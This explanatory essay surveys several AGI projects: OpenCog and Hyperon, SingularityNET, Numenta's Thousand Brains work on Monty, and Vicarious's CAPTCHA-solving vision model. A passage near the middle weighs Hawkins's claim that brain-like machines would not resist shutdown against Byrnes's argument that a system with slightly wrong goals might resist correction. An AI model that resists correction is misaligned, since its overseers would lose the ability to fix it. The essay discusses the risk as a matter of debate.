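MOSES, the evolutionary method, searches for short programs that do a task well. It starts with a simple program, makes many variations, scores each one and keeps the best. It also looks for features that the best programs share and uses them to choose the next variations. MOSES can discover a procedure that nobody has described, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length.

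Goertzel's central claim, which he calls cognitive synergy, is that the methods can help each other overcome such limits. If a virtual dog were learning to fetch, for example, MOSES could breed programs for its movements, but testing every candidate in the simulated world would take too long. PLN could use what the dog knows about similar games to reject the hopeless ones, while ECAN kept both methods focused on the ball and the person throwing it. If PLN lacked a useful premise, MOSES could search the dog's past experience for one.

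The idea is plausible, since people also use several kinds of memory and switch between them, but there is little evidence that it works on a large scale. Two of Goertzel's works describe what a completed system should do. *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, which he calls a thought experiment, follows the methods through a task in a simulated world. He finished a two-volume book on the design in 2010 with a chapter on how the system would respond to the request "Build me something surprising out of blocks."

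Goertzel says that the main gains in intelligence will come only when all the parts work together, and that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of its abilities. If he is right, poor results from an incomplete system are weak evidence against the design, but decades of partial systems also provide little evidence for it. A smaller version of the claim, that two methods sharing an Atomspace should do clearly better on some difficult task than either does alone, is easier to test.

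A member of the AGI mailing list complained in the early 2020s that MOSES had never got beyond toy problems and that the Atomspace had never properly integrated the different methods, except in some language work. Goertzel replied that the critic had left out PLN, which he considered the most important part, and that the integration was much further along in biomedical research than in language.

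### The token sale and Sophia

In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI programs can sell services to people and to each other. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no single company controls. He hoped that trade among many specialised programs would contribute to general AI, and that the marketplace would fund OpenCog without giving a large company control of it.

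SingularityNET raised its money by selling digital tokens that buyers could spend on the platform or resell. The tokens were also meant to give buyers a say in its governance. According to Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017), the project offered 500 million "AGI tokens". FinSMEs (2017) reports that the public sale in December sold out in under a minute and raised $36 million, after would-be buyers had offered $361 million. A token sale suits a distant goal like AGI because buyers can hope to profit from a rising price long before there is a product, but this also makes the demand poor evidence that the technology worked.

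Much of the publicity came from Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, where Goertzel was chief scientist. The company used the robot to announce the token sale at a conference in Lisbon, and SingularityNET gave it the title of Chief Humanoid. Goertzel explained around this time that Sophia had three kinds of software: scripts for its speeches, a chatbot that chose from stock replies in ordinary conversation, and OpenCog, which was still at the research stage.

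In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who had built up Facebook's AI research laboratory, called the presentation of Sophia a sham and accused a news site of complicity after it published an interview with the robot. Goertzel had already told The Verge that he would not describe Sophia's software as AGI, but he defended the robot as a way to make people feel that AGI was possible. He was frank about the technology, but audiences saw a lifelike face and heard fluent answers, and few could tell a script from reasoning. Sophia's performances were therefore very weak evidence about OpenCog.

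In 2024 SingularityNET joined other blockchain companies in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, with Goertzel as chief executive. The members plan to provide open infrastructure for AI that no single company owns.

### The Hyperon rewrite

By about 2020 OpenCog had become hard to use and to run on a large scale. Two of its developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to a popular neural network library, but OpenCog was much slower than the networks and slowed them down. The team decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as OpenCog Hyperon.

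The biggest change is a new programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because some had ended up spending 30-year careers on the language. He made an exception because his team already had many methods to implement in it. Programs in MeTTa are themselves part of the Atomspace, so the system can search, reason about and rewrite its own code just as it does its other knowledge.

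MeTTa's basic operation is pattern matching. Suppose the Atomspace contains `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))`, where `$x` can stand for anything. To find what follows from `(Human Socrates)`, MeTTa puts Socrates in place of `$x` and returns `(Mortal Socrates)`. It can also work backwards. Given a rule that green things are frogs that croak and eat flies, and facts about a frog called Fritz, it can answer "what is green?" with "Fritz". Programmers can build methods such as PLN from many such steps.

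Hyperon also has a distributed Atomspace, which spreads the network over many computers. PRIMUS is the design for a whole mind that Goertzel's team wants to run on Hyperon. It keeps PLN, MOSES and ECAN and adds newer methods. One of them, WILLIAM, looks for ways to compress data, since a short description often reveals a general pattern. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported that Hyperon and PRIMUS were supporting pilots in game AI, bioinformatics, mathematics and social robotics by 2025. Pilots alone don't show that the software works better than the alternatives.

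In the early 2020s, Goertzel estimated that an advanced test version would take 18 to 24 months if resources held up. The ASI Alliance released Hyperon Alpha 1 in November 2025. Developers could download the framework and write programs for it, which was progress after years of design work. The alliance called the new Atomspace and MeTTa "extremely fast and scalable" but gave no measurements, and it left good performance on denser workloads to later modules. Most importantly, the alpha was a set of tools for building an AGI, and the team had yet to build the AGI itself.

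### OmegaClaw and OpenBGI

OmegaClaw was the first Hyperon product that an ordinary person could easily talk to, according to Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*. It is software for building AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps. Its core is a loop of about 200 lines of MeTTa. On each pass, the agent reads new messages, chooses a skill and acts. It keeps some information in a working memory and stores the rest in a long-term memory and an Atomspace.

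A large language model directs the reasoning. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, the model sends some problems to PLN and others to Non-Axiomatic Logic, a second system for uncertain reasoning developed by Pei Wang, Goertzel's former colleague at Webmind. People can inspect the steps of these formal inferences much more easily than a language model's internal calculations. Anyone can try the system by chatting with Oma, an agent on the messaging service Telegram.

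OmegaClaw therefore demonstrates that Hyperon can serve as the memory and reasoning component of a working agent. It doesn't yet demonstrate cognitive synergy, because a language model can hold a good conversation and solve many problems without an Atomspace. Giving the same language model the same tasks with and without Hyperon would be a useful test. *OmegaClaw Core*, the project's own description, also promises "autonomous self-improvement". In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel outlines a cycle in which a group of agents would take a battery of tests and the team would then guide changes to the agents' components. This was a proposal from a meeting after the AGI-26 conference, and the improvement had yet to happen.

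Goertzel also began to set up another organisation in 2026. *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* describes a foundation to control the open-source code and a commercial arm, OpenBGI Labs, to sell applications in fields such as medicine and robotics. He was still looking for researchers, managers and investors. He argued partly that larger language models were bringing diminishing gains, which would give other designs an opening. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later that year, so the opening was at least less obvious than he had suggested.

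### Goertzel's forecasts

Goertzel has often given dates for general AI. The New Atlantis (2009) reports that he gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and was now saying that seven years were left. He gave another date in *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* (2013), a request to the financier's foundation. The proposal is not evidence that he received a grant. Later dates come from a talk listed by the Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute at Florida Atlantic University, Koetsier's interview *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, Goertzel's article *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026), and a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

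| Forecast made | Date for general AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Mid-2002 | Webmind had closed in April 2001 |
| 2006 | 2016, if people really tried | OpenCog was still an incomplete research system |
| 2007 | 2020, or about 2012 for Novamente, with enough funding | Around 2020 the team decided to rebuild OpenCog |
| 2011 | 2019–21, with self-improvement in 2021–23 | Hyperon was still in development in 2023 |
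| 2013 | 2021, under the proposed programme | Hyperon was at an early stage |
| 2023 | 2028 | Still open |
| 2024 | 2027–32 | Still open |
| January 2026 | Most likely 2027–28 | Still open |
| Later in 2026 | 12 to 18 months at the earliest; 2029 in the debate | Still open |

Most of Goertzel's forecasts up to 2013 depended on funding, so he can say they failed only because the funding condition was not met. This makes them hard to refute and of little use to anyone who wanted to know when AGI would arrive. His later forecasts cover the whole field. If a large laboratory builds AGI in 2028, he will have been right about the timing, but that won't be evidence for his design. In January 2026 he also expected AI to contribute to longstanding mathematical problems that year, possibly including a Millennium Prize problem. This happened within months, but the Navier–Stokes result came from OpenAI.

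### Was money the problem?

Goertzel blames the missed dates mainly on his team never having enough money for the engineering. In his email to the AGI list, he wrote that the computing time for GPT-3 alone had cost substantially more than all the money ever spent on OpenCog. He conceded that weaknesses in the old software would have made human-level AI very awkward to reach, but thought more money would have let the team fix them much sooner.

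In *what would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) budgeted for 33 people, including ten AI programmers and five engineers to make OpenCog run efficiently on many machines. At $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year. Hardware and an office brought this to $5 million, or $25 million over five years. In a cheaper country, $10 million to $13 million might be enough. He bet that by the end of the five years the team would have an "AGI toddler", a basic general intelligence that people could then teach. He was sure of dramatic progress within three to five years, even if the toddler took seven or eight.

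The token sale raised $36 million, well above the budget even after adjusting for inflation. Goertzel wrote in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* that he finally had "some significant funding" for his AGI visions. Five years later, at the end of 2022, the team had not built a toddler-level AGI and was still rebuilding the software it would need. The first alpha came almost eight years after the sale.

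The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SingularityNET also had to build a marketplace and its blockchain software, and it is unclear how much of the money reached OpenCog and Hyperon. If the share was small, the 2010 plan never got a proper trial. Webmind came closer to one, with an AGI team of about 45, larger than the one Goertzel later asked for. But it had about three years instead of five, slower computers and a less developed design, and it ended with a program that was too slow to teach.

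The comparison with GPT-3 is also hard to reconcile with the 2010 budget, which left only about $0.7 million a year for hardware and the office. Goertzel believed then that existing computers were powerful enough and that he mainly lacked programmers. Either his design needs computing on the scale of GPT-3 and he greatly underestimated its cost, or it doesn't and the lack of a GPT-3-sized budget cannot explain why OpenCog achieved so little. More money would probably have brought Hyperon forward by several years, but OmegaClaw has not yet shown whether Hyperon's methods can produce general intelligence.

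## Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project: copying the neocortex

Numenta is a Californian company that Jeff Hawkins co-founded in 2005 to work out how the human neocortex works and build machines on the same principles. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which people use to see, speak and reason. Hawkins wanted to start from the one system that already has general intelligence, whereas Goertzel combined methods that computer scientists had invented. Hawkins's research produced two theories, hierarchical temporal memory and the Thousand Brains Theory. A separate nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, is now trying to build a new kind of AI based on the Thousand Brains Theory.

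Hawkins had made a fortune in handheld computers. He founded Palm in 1992 and designed the PalmPilot, a pocket organiser with a stylus (Quach, 2024, *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*). He later co-founded Handspring and designed its Treo smartphone. From 2002 to 2005, he directed the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, according to MIT Technology Review's *Jeff Hawkins*. He had created this nonprofit to study the neocortex, and while there he developed the theory in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). According to STVP's *Jeff Hawkins*, a profile from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, he co-founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, who had also founded Handspring with him, and Dileep George, who later co-founded Vicarious.

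Numenta's first public aim was fairly modest. Vision Systems Design's *Numenta formed by Jeff Hawkins to apply neuroscience research to computing problems* (2005) describes a new kind of memory, modelled on the cortex, for problems in pattern recognition and machine learning. Twenty years later, Hawkins said the company had always aimed both to reverse-engineer the neocortex and to use what it learned to advance AI. Private investors and venture capitalists have funded most of this work. The company has stayed small, with 20 employees in both 2023 and early 2025.

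### Hierarchical temporal memory

Hawkins argued in *On Intelligence* that the neocortex constantly predicts its next sensory input, and that this prediction is the core of intelligence. Numenta tried to turn this idea into software with hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). Later versions of HTM store each input as a sparse distributed representation, a pattern in which only a few of many units are active, typically 40 of 2,048 (about 2%). Similar inputs share many active units, so the program can treat them alike.

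To predict a sequence, the program also has to remember what came before. Suppose it has seen the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. After C, it should predict D if the sequence began with A, and Y if it began with X. HTM handles this by putting several cells, often 32, inside each unit. The letter C always activates the same 40 units, but it activates different cells in them depending on the first letter, so C can lead to different predictions.

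Each cell is linked to other cells and becomes ready to fire when enough of them are active. If the next input activates its unit, the cell fires first and suppresses its neighbours. If no cell in the unit was ready, all of them fire, which signals that the input was unexpected. After every input, the program slightly strengthens the links that led to correct predictions and weakens those that led to wrong ones, so it keeps learning while in use and needs no separate training phase.

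The method depends on unrelated patterns rarely being confused, and simple arithmetic shows why they aren't. Each of the 40 active units in one random pattern has a 40 in 2,048 chance of being active in another. On average, then, the two patterns share 40 × 40/2,048 = 0.78 active units. The chance that they share exactly *b* is:

P(b) = C(40, b) × C(2008, 40 − b) / C(2048, 40)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first term counts the ways to choose the shared units, the second counts the ways to choose the rest from the 2,008 units that are inactive in the first pattern, and the denominator counts all possible patterns, about 2.4 × 10^84. The formula gives a 45% chance that two random patterns share no units and about a 2.5 × 10^−26 chance that they share 20 or more. A cell can therefore tolerate noise by responding to any pattern that contains half of the 40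 units it is tuned to detect, and still almost never respond to a random one. Patterns from real data are not random, so the true margin for error is smaller, but it is still large.

### Anomaly detection

HTM's main practical use was spotting unusual events in streams of measurements. Numenta sold Grok, which monitored computer servers. It learned the normal pattern of figures such as processor load and raised an alert when its predictions failed. The company later licensed the technology to another firm.

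In 2015 Numenta published a test for such programs, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark. It has 58 data series, including server measurements and taxi demand in New York. Programs gain points for detecting anomalies early and lose points for false alarms. HTM scored about 70 out of 100, compared with 11 for a program that guessed at random. An outside developer's much simpler program scored almost the same as HTM. In 2021 the computer scientists Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued that several popular anomaly tests, including Numenta's, had mislabelled data. The taxi series, for example, had unusual days that the official answers left out, so a program could lose points for finding them.

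Numenta's researchers also compared HTM with a long short-term memory network, then the standard neural network for sequences, at predicting taxi demand two and a half hours ahead. HTM was about as accurate and adapted faster after the researchers changed the daily pattern of demand, an advantage for data that keeps changing. But HTM had no comparable success with language or images, where ordinary neural networks were improving quickly, and few researchers outside Numenta adopted it.

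### The Thousand Brains Theory

HTM could learn which inputs tend to follow others, but it did not explain well how a brain learns the shape of an object. Hawkins's second theory is meant to explain this. It starts from a proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed that the neocortex has much the same structure everywhere and suggested that it consists of many copies of one basic circuit, the cortical column, about half a millimetre across. If he was right, vision, touch and language all use the same method, and engineers who understood one column could copy it many times. But if columns in different areas work in importantly different ways, a machine that copies the visual ones may never do much beyond vision.

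In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) say they think a column receives both a sensation and information about how the sensor is moving. If you run one fingertip over a mug in the dark, a single touch could come from many objects. But a column that keeps track of the finger's position on the mug can record a curved edge here and a handle there, and so build up a three-dimensional model of the mug. It stores each feature at a location in a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. Hawkins and colleagues think columns track these locations with something like grid cells, which other neuroscientists had found in a different part of the brain, where they track an animal's position in its surroundings.

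Many columns learn a model of the same mug, some through touch and others through sight, which gives the theory its name. The columns vote on what the object is through the links between them. If one column's input fits a mug or a bowl and another's fits a mug or a jug, the vote favours the mug. The theory uses this voting to explain why a person can often recognise an object at once by grasping it with the whole hand, but needs several movements with one finger.

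Hawkins and colleagues argue that columns in all areas of the cortex can model whole objects, whereas in the standard account of vision, early areas detect simple features such as edges and only later areas recognise whole objects. They also argue that connections between areas record how objects fit together. In their account, when someone looks at a mug with a logo, one column models the logo while another models the mug. The columns learn the relationship between the two one location at a time, so they can handle a logo that bends halfway along.

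Some findings fit the theory. Hawkins and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment on monkeys in which some cells in the first visual area kept responding to the same edge when the animal tilted. They also predicted a type of connection in the thalamus, which passes sensory signals to the cortex, and then found that other researchers had already reported it. But searching existing papers for support is a weaker test than a new experiment, and Hawkins and colleagues list several predictions they believe nobody has tested.

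### How Monty recognises an object

Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the first software that implements the theory. It borrows the general principles without simulating neurons, so its results bear on whether the design is useful and are only weak evidence about the brain. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, describe its main parts:

- A sensor module turns raw data from a small patch, such as a camera's view of part of a mug, into a message.
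- A learning module, the counterpart of a cortical column, stores models of objects and works out which one it is sensing.
- The motor system moves the sensors.

All messages use the same format, the Cortical Messaging Protocol. Each message gives a location and orientation in shared coordinates, and can add features such as colour or curvature. Because the format doesn't depend on the type of sensor, a touch module could in principle exchange votes with a vision module.

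A learning module's model of an object is a set of points, each with a location, the orientation of the surface there and other features. To identify an object, the module keeps a large set of hypotheses. Each one specifies an object, its rotation, the sensor's location on it and a score for the evidence so far. When the sensor moves by a distance and direction *v*, the module updates the location *x* in every hypothesis according to the rotation *R* that the hypothesis assumes:

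x(new) = x(old) + R⁻¹v

R⁻¹ reverses the rotation, which converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. For example, when the sensor moves straight up, it gets closer to the rim if the mug is standing, but goes around the curved wall if the mug is lying on its side. The module compares what its model has near each new location with what the sensor finds. A good match raises the hypothesis's score. A mismatch in surface orientation lowers it, but a mismatch in colour doesn't, so Monty relies mostly on shape. Monty stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of all the others, or after a limit such as 500 steps.

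Monty can also choose where to look next. It lines up its two leading candidates in their estimated positions, then finds the point on the first that is farthest from the second. If the candidates are a mug and a soup can, that point is on the mug's handle. When several learning modules work together, each adjusts its votes for the distance between the sensors. If one module's best guess is that its finger is on the rim of a mug, its vote can indicate which part of the mug another module's finger should be on.

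### Tests on 77 household objects

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator with 77 objects from a standard set of household items. During learning, Monty saw each object in 14 rotations and received the object's name and exact rotation. It then had to move a small sensor over an object to identify the object and its rotation.

| Test condition | Correctly identified | Median error in rotation |
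|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar rotations, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, noisy sensors, all objects blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Random guessing would be right 1.3% of the time. The last row is probably the most impressive, because Monty had never seen the objects in that colour and many of them have similar shapes. The scoring of rotation errors is a little generous, because when Monty classes several rotations of a symmetrical object as indistinguishable, the score uses the one closest to the truth. This choice is reasonable, since Leadholm and colleagues checked that these rotations did look alike.

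Voting, another part of the theory, helped a great deal. With more sensors and learning modules, Monty needed far fewer steps and was about as accurate. Choosing where to look helped much less. In a version that followed surfaces like a finger, it raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. That version already followed edges and handles by a fixed rule, which provided most of the benefit.

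### Comparison with neural networks

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, a widely used type of neural network for images. They restricted Monty to one viewpoint at a time so that it couldn't look behind an object. After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of them in new rotations, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer trained from scratch. After eight views of each object, or 616 examples in total, Monty reached 88%. Its average rotation error was still 46°, so it often identified an object correctly but misjudged its orientation.

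A network that had already trained on 14 million other images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty did, but it was worse at judging rotation. Counting that earlier training, Monty needed about 528 million times less computation than this network. The figure is accurate, but the earlier training taught the network to distinguish more than 21,000 kinds of things, knowledge its owner can reuse for many other tasks, while Monty's training taught it 77 objects. The network trained from scratch is a closer comparison, and Monty still used at least tens of thousands of times less computation than it did.

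Monty's design also helped. Its sensor module uses depth data to calculate where each surface is and which way it faces, and its learning module works in three-dimensional coordinates. The networks received depth data too but had to learn the geometry from examples. Building in the right assumptions is a legitimate way to reduce the data needed, and doing so is the point of the theory. But assumptions that suit solid objects may not help much with other problems.

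The experiment on continual learning has a similar limitation. Leadholm and colleagues taught the systems one object at a time. Monty remembered nearly all of them, while the network overwrote what it had learned earlier, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. Monty largely avoids this because it stores each new object separately. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty ended up with about 4 million parameters, compared with the network's 86 million, and that an earlier model with a fixed amount of memory also resisted forgetting. But the experiment did not let the network review old examples while it learned new ones, and such review is a standard remedy for forgetting.

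Monty stores each object separately, so the computation needed to recognise something grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows. At that rate, a version that knew 10,000 objects would need about 130 times as much computation for each recognition as one that knew 77. Leadholm and colleagues expect future versions to reduce the computation needed by merging models and reusing their parts.

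The paper presents Monty as a first demonstration and says it isn't meant to prove that Monty beats every other learning system. The Thousand Brains Project was less careful in its announcement, *Major Milestone Alert 🚨 Two new papers!*, which said that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers" and is eight orders of magnitude more efficient, but left out the conditions under which those claims are true.

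### What Monty has yet to do

The theory is meant to cover much more than household objects, as it holds that people use reference frames for everything they know, including mathematics and society. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), which set out the plan for Monty, likewise says learning modules should model things "at any level of abstraction". The 2025 experiments did not test these broader claims. They also left out objects that move or change, actions that alter the world, and learning without labels, which Leadholm and colleagues say Monty is designed to do.

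The team has since worked on some of the gaps. Its *Object Behaviors* proposes that columns could learn the timing of events and vote on how an object is behaving, as they do on what it is. *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a talk by the executive director, Viviane Clay, also covers a robot hackathon and work on ultrasound. Another priority is compositional objects, such as the mug with a logo. In January 2026, the team discussed whether to publish on this or spend the time on development (*Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models*). When Hawkins and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026, they still listed compositional learning among the ideas not yet tested in computer models.

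Language and abstract planning are further away. In a public session recorded in the Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), people asked how soon Monty would learn language and how the team would extend it to abstract thought. The project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025) lists the team's goals for the year as expanding the community, building a platform and adding capabilities. In the project's forum thread *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, one user reports that Hawkins accepts the definition of AGI behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, a system that can efficiently learn new skills outside its training data. Monty learns to recognise new objects efficiently, but object recognition is still a single skill.

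At least one outsider has found a gap between the theory and the software. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) points out that the theory treats the order of sensations as essential, but Monty's object models don't record it. Someone who traces a mug's handle from left to right feels its parts in a particular order, which could help to identify the mug. The paper proposes a version that keeps the order by using brief pulses like those of real neurons, and includes about 450 lines of code and three predictions about when this should help. Outside proposals like this are a benefit of publishing the code, which Cycorp never did with the full version of Cyc.

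### Faster networks and a separate nonprofit

While part of Numenta worked on a replacement for deep learning, another part reduced the computation that deep learning needs. Like HTM, this work relied on sparsity. If 90% of a network's weights and 90% of the signals passing through it are zero, only about 1% of the multiplications (0.1 × 0.1) affect the result. A program that skips the rest can in principle run much faster, but ordinary chips are poor at skipping zeros scattered at random, so the zeros need to be arranged carefully.

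In 2023 Numenta launched NuPIC, a product for running language models on ordinary processors, reusing the name of its earlier HTM software. It described this generation of products as its first commercial ones, although it had sold Grok years earlier. By version 2.0, Numenta (2024) was quoting its chief executive, Subutai Ahmad, asking "Why would anyone want to deploy GPUs anymore?" The company worked closely with the chipmaker Intel, which promoted the results as a customer success. This work brought in revenue, as consulting had for Goertzel's Novamente, but it improved the kind of AI that Hawkins considered a dead end.

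The Gates Foundation provided new money for the original goal. It approached Hawkins because it thought current AI had limitations and hoped his approach would help with global health. Gates Foundation's *Thousand Brains Project* (2024) records a grant of $2,690,496 over 24 months, starting in May 2024. Hawkins told Quach that he would have built brain-based AI 20 or 40 years earlier if he had known how, and that he now knew how. Quach also reports that Hawkins's critics think he cares more about grand theories than practical uses.

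Numenta released Monty's code in November 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use or change it, including for profit. Nellis reported in *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model* that the company hoped Monty would need less energy and data than existing technology. In January 2025 Numenta announced that the Thousand Brains Project had become an independent nonprofit, with Clay as executive director and seven other full-time employees. Hawkins became an adviser and board member of the nonprofit and stayed on Numenta's board. Numenta also promised not to enforce its patents on the approach. The grant was about $1.35 million a year, or roughly $168,000 for each of the eight people, so it could have covered most of the project's costs while it lasted.

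The original grant period ended around May 2026, but the project was still publishing that August. The revised theory paper also credits funding from Numenta and a South Korean government research programme. Numenta kept the business of speeding up neural networks, so the nonprofit is now the clearer example of an independent AGI venture. With eight people and only a few years of work on Monty, it has not failed as Cyc did, but it is much further from its goal than the comparison with vision transformers might suggest.

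### Hawkins on the danger of intelligent machines

Hawkins thinks machines built on his theory would not be dangerous in themselves. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that fear, ambition and the urge to survive come from older parts of the brain, while the neocortex learns a model of the world. He compares this model to a map, which can show someone how to reach a town but has no desire to go there. He concludes that a machine with only the equivalent of a neocortex would have no desire to take over or to avoid being switched off, unless its builders added one.

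He also doubts that a machine could suddenly become vastly more intelligent, because learning about the world takes time and experiments. He finds it implausible that a machine would follow one instruction to disaster while ignoring orders to stop. He does see dangers in people misusing intelligent machines and in machines that can copy themselves, which he advises against building.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, accepts much of Hawkins's division of the brain but draws a different conclusion from it. He argues that a machine that only models the world is of limited use, so people will want one that acts, and they will have to give it goals. Nobody yet knows how to make sure a very capable system has exactly the goals its designers intended. If the goals are slightly wrong, then even without a survival instinct the system may have a reason to resist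 correction, which would stop it from achieving them.

Byrnes's argument is stronger, because it doesn't require the danger to come from the neocortex. Monty already has a component that sets goals, though for now these are harmless, such as moving a sensor to a mug's handle. Leadholm and colleagues want later versions to change their surroundings, which will require a different kind of goal. The code is open, so anyone can add such goals and ignore Hawkins's advice about which drives to leave out.

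## Vicarious: from a theory of vision to factory robots

Vicarious was a Californian company that tried to build human-level AI using principles taken from the brain, beginning with vision. D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded it in 2010. George had been chief technology officer of Numenta, which he co-founded while finishing his doctorate at Stanford, and Phoenix had run a small company that collected customer feedback on touchscreens. Vicarious raised about $250 million, published two notable papers in 2017 and increasingly focused on factory robots. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022.

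Like Hawkins, George thought the neocortex used one general method for many tasks. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) explains why he and his colleagues looked to the brain for that method. Built-in assumptions make learning faster but limit the range of problems a method can handle. The researchers saw the brain as proof that some set of assumptions lets a child learn from a few examples and is still broad enough for everything people do. They defined AGI as an artificial version of human general intelligence and thought children's abilities were a good enough specification to work from.

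The founders asked investors to be patient. According to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, Vicarious was a flexible-purpose corporation, a Californian type of company that can put social benefit ahead of profit, and Phoenix did not expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028. He later told ZDNet, in *The ghost in the machine*, that anything the company sold in the meantime would be "a side effect of the research". The first full product might not appear until 2031.

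Investors accepted these terms. Good Ventures, the investment firm of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, led a $15 million round in 2012. Vicarious (2020) lists Mark Zuckerberg, Peter Thiel and Vinod Khosla among the investors in a $40 million round in 2014, which Elon Musk also joined. Jeff Bezos added an undisclosed amount, and Mangalindan's *In development* (2015) puts the total by then at $70 million. A $50 million round led by Khosla's firm in 2017 raised it to about $138 million. IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company* gives a final total of $250 million and names Samsung as another backer. More than $110 million therefore seems to have arrived after the 2017 round, when Vicarious was already moving into robotics.

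### The CAPTCHA claim

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. The classic version shows distorted, crowded letters that a visitor has to type. In October 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could reliably solve modern CAPTCHAs, including Google's, with a success rate of up to 90% (Vicarious, 2013). Researchers consider a type of CAPTCHA broken once a program can solve 1% of them, because the program can keep trying. George argued that an algorithm that solved vision in general would be a general AI, and that solving CAPTCHAs was a step towards one.

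Vicarious released a video but no paper, and Scientific American found several researchers who wanted more evidence. Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had heard some 50 such claims in ten years and could not tell how much better this one was. Yann LeCun, then at New York University, pointed out that other groups had published their results and used shared benchmarks, so anyone could compare them. Nils Nilsson, who had supervised George's doctorate, thought it was probably a good advance but said he would need to know more.

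George replied that papers make researchers think one year ahead, while Vicarious wanted to think much further. Phoenix added that he did not want to give spammers ideas. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders had no way to check the claim. Earlier programs had beaten particular CAPTCHAs by exploiting weaknesses that a small redesign could fix, and a video could not rule out that Vicarious had done the same. The company published its method in the journal *Science* in October 2017. *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency* (Spanier, 2018) notes that Vicarious also released code.

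### The recursive cortical network

The method, called the recursive cortical network (RCN), is a generative model, meaning that it describes how objects produce images. It recognises the objects in an image by finding the combination that best explains the image.

RCN has separate models for an object's contours and its surface. The surface model covers colour and texture, and assumes that neighbouring patches look alike unless a contour runs between them. George and colleagues took this division from the visual cortex, where different groups of cells respond mainly to edges and to patches of colour or brightness. It also fits people's ability to recognise a rainbow-coloured banana or a chair made of ice the first time they see one. Similarly, a program that has learned the outline of an A can recognise a striped A on first sight.

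The contour model is a hierarchy. For a square, for example, the bottom level has short line segments, the next level combines them into four corners, and the top level combines the corners into a square. Pools between the levels each contain slightly different versions of the same feature, such as a line segment shifted by a few pixels. Any version in a pool can stand for the feature, so the network can still recognise a stretched or slanted letter.

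Pools alone would allow too much variation. If a letter had ten segments and each could take nine positions, it would have 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible shapes, and in most of them the strokes would no longer join up. Lateral connections prevent this by linking the choices in neighbouring pools. When one segment moves to the left, the segments next to it have to move compatibly, which keeps the contour continuous.

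Recognition starts with a forward pass, which carries evidence from the image up the hierarchy and produces a list of likely letters. Some will be wrong because the evidence is local. When a "u" and an "n" touch, part of the pair can look like an "m". A backward pass then runs down from the likely letters and checks which contours each can account for. The network drops the "m" because it leaves a stroke unexplained while "un" accounts for them all, a process known as explaining away.

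George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025), in *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, illustrate the principle with three features and three pixels. Feature *a* turns on the first two pixels, *c* turns on the last two, and *b* turns on all three. If all three pixels are on, each feature has some support. Suppose that each is present 10% of the time, independently of the others. The two simplest explanations then have these probabilities:

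*b* alone: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

*a* and *c* without *b*: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009

The first is nine times as likely, because it needs only one feature to be present. Across all combinations that could turn on all three pixels, the chance that *a* is present is about 17%, even though both of its pixels are on.

Because a real image involves far too many combinations to list, RCN uses belief propagation, in which each unit repeatedly sends its neighbours a summary of its results so far. This method is not guaranteed to find the right answer in a network with loops, and RCN has many loops. George and colleagues found that it worked better when they sent the messages in an order based on the timing of activity in the cortex.

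### Accuracy and training data

To solve Google's reCAPTCHA, the researchers trained RCN on five clean examples of each character, according to *Science* coverage in *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*. It solved 66.6% of the tests, compared with about 87% for people, who sometimes disagree about what a distorted letter is. Its accuracy was 64.4% on BotDetect's CAPTCHAs, 57.4% on Yahoo's and 57.1% on PayPal's.

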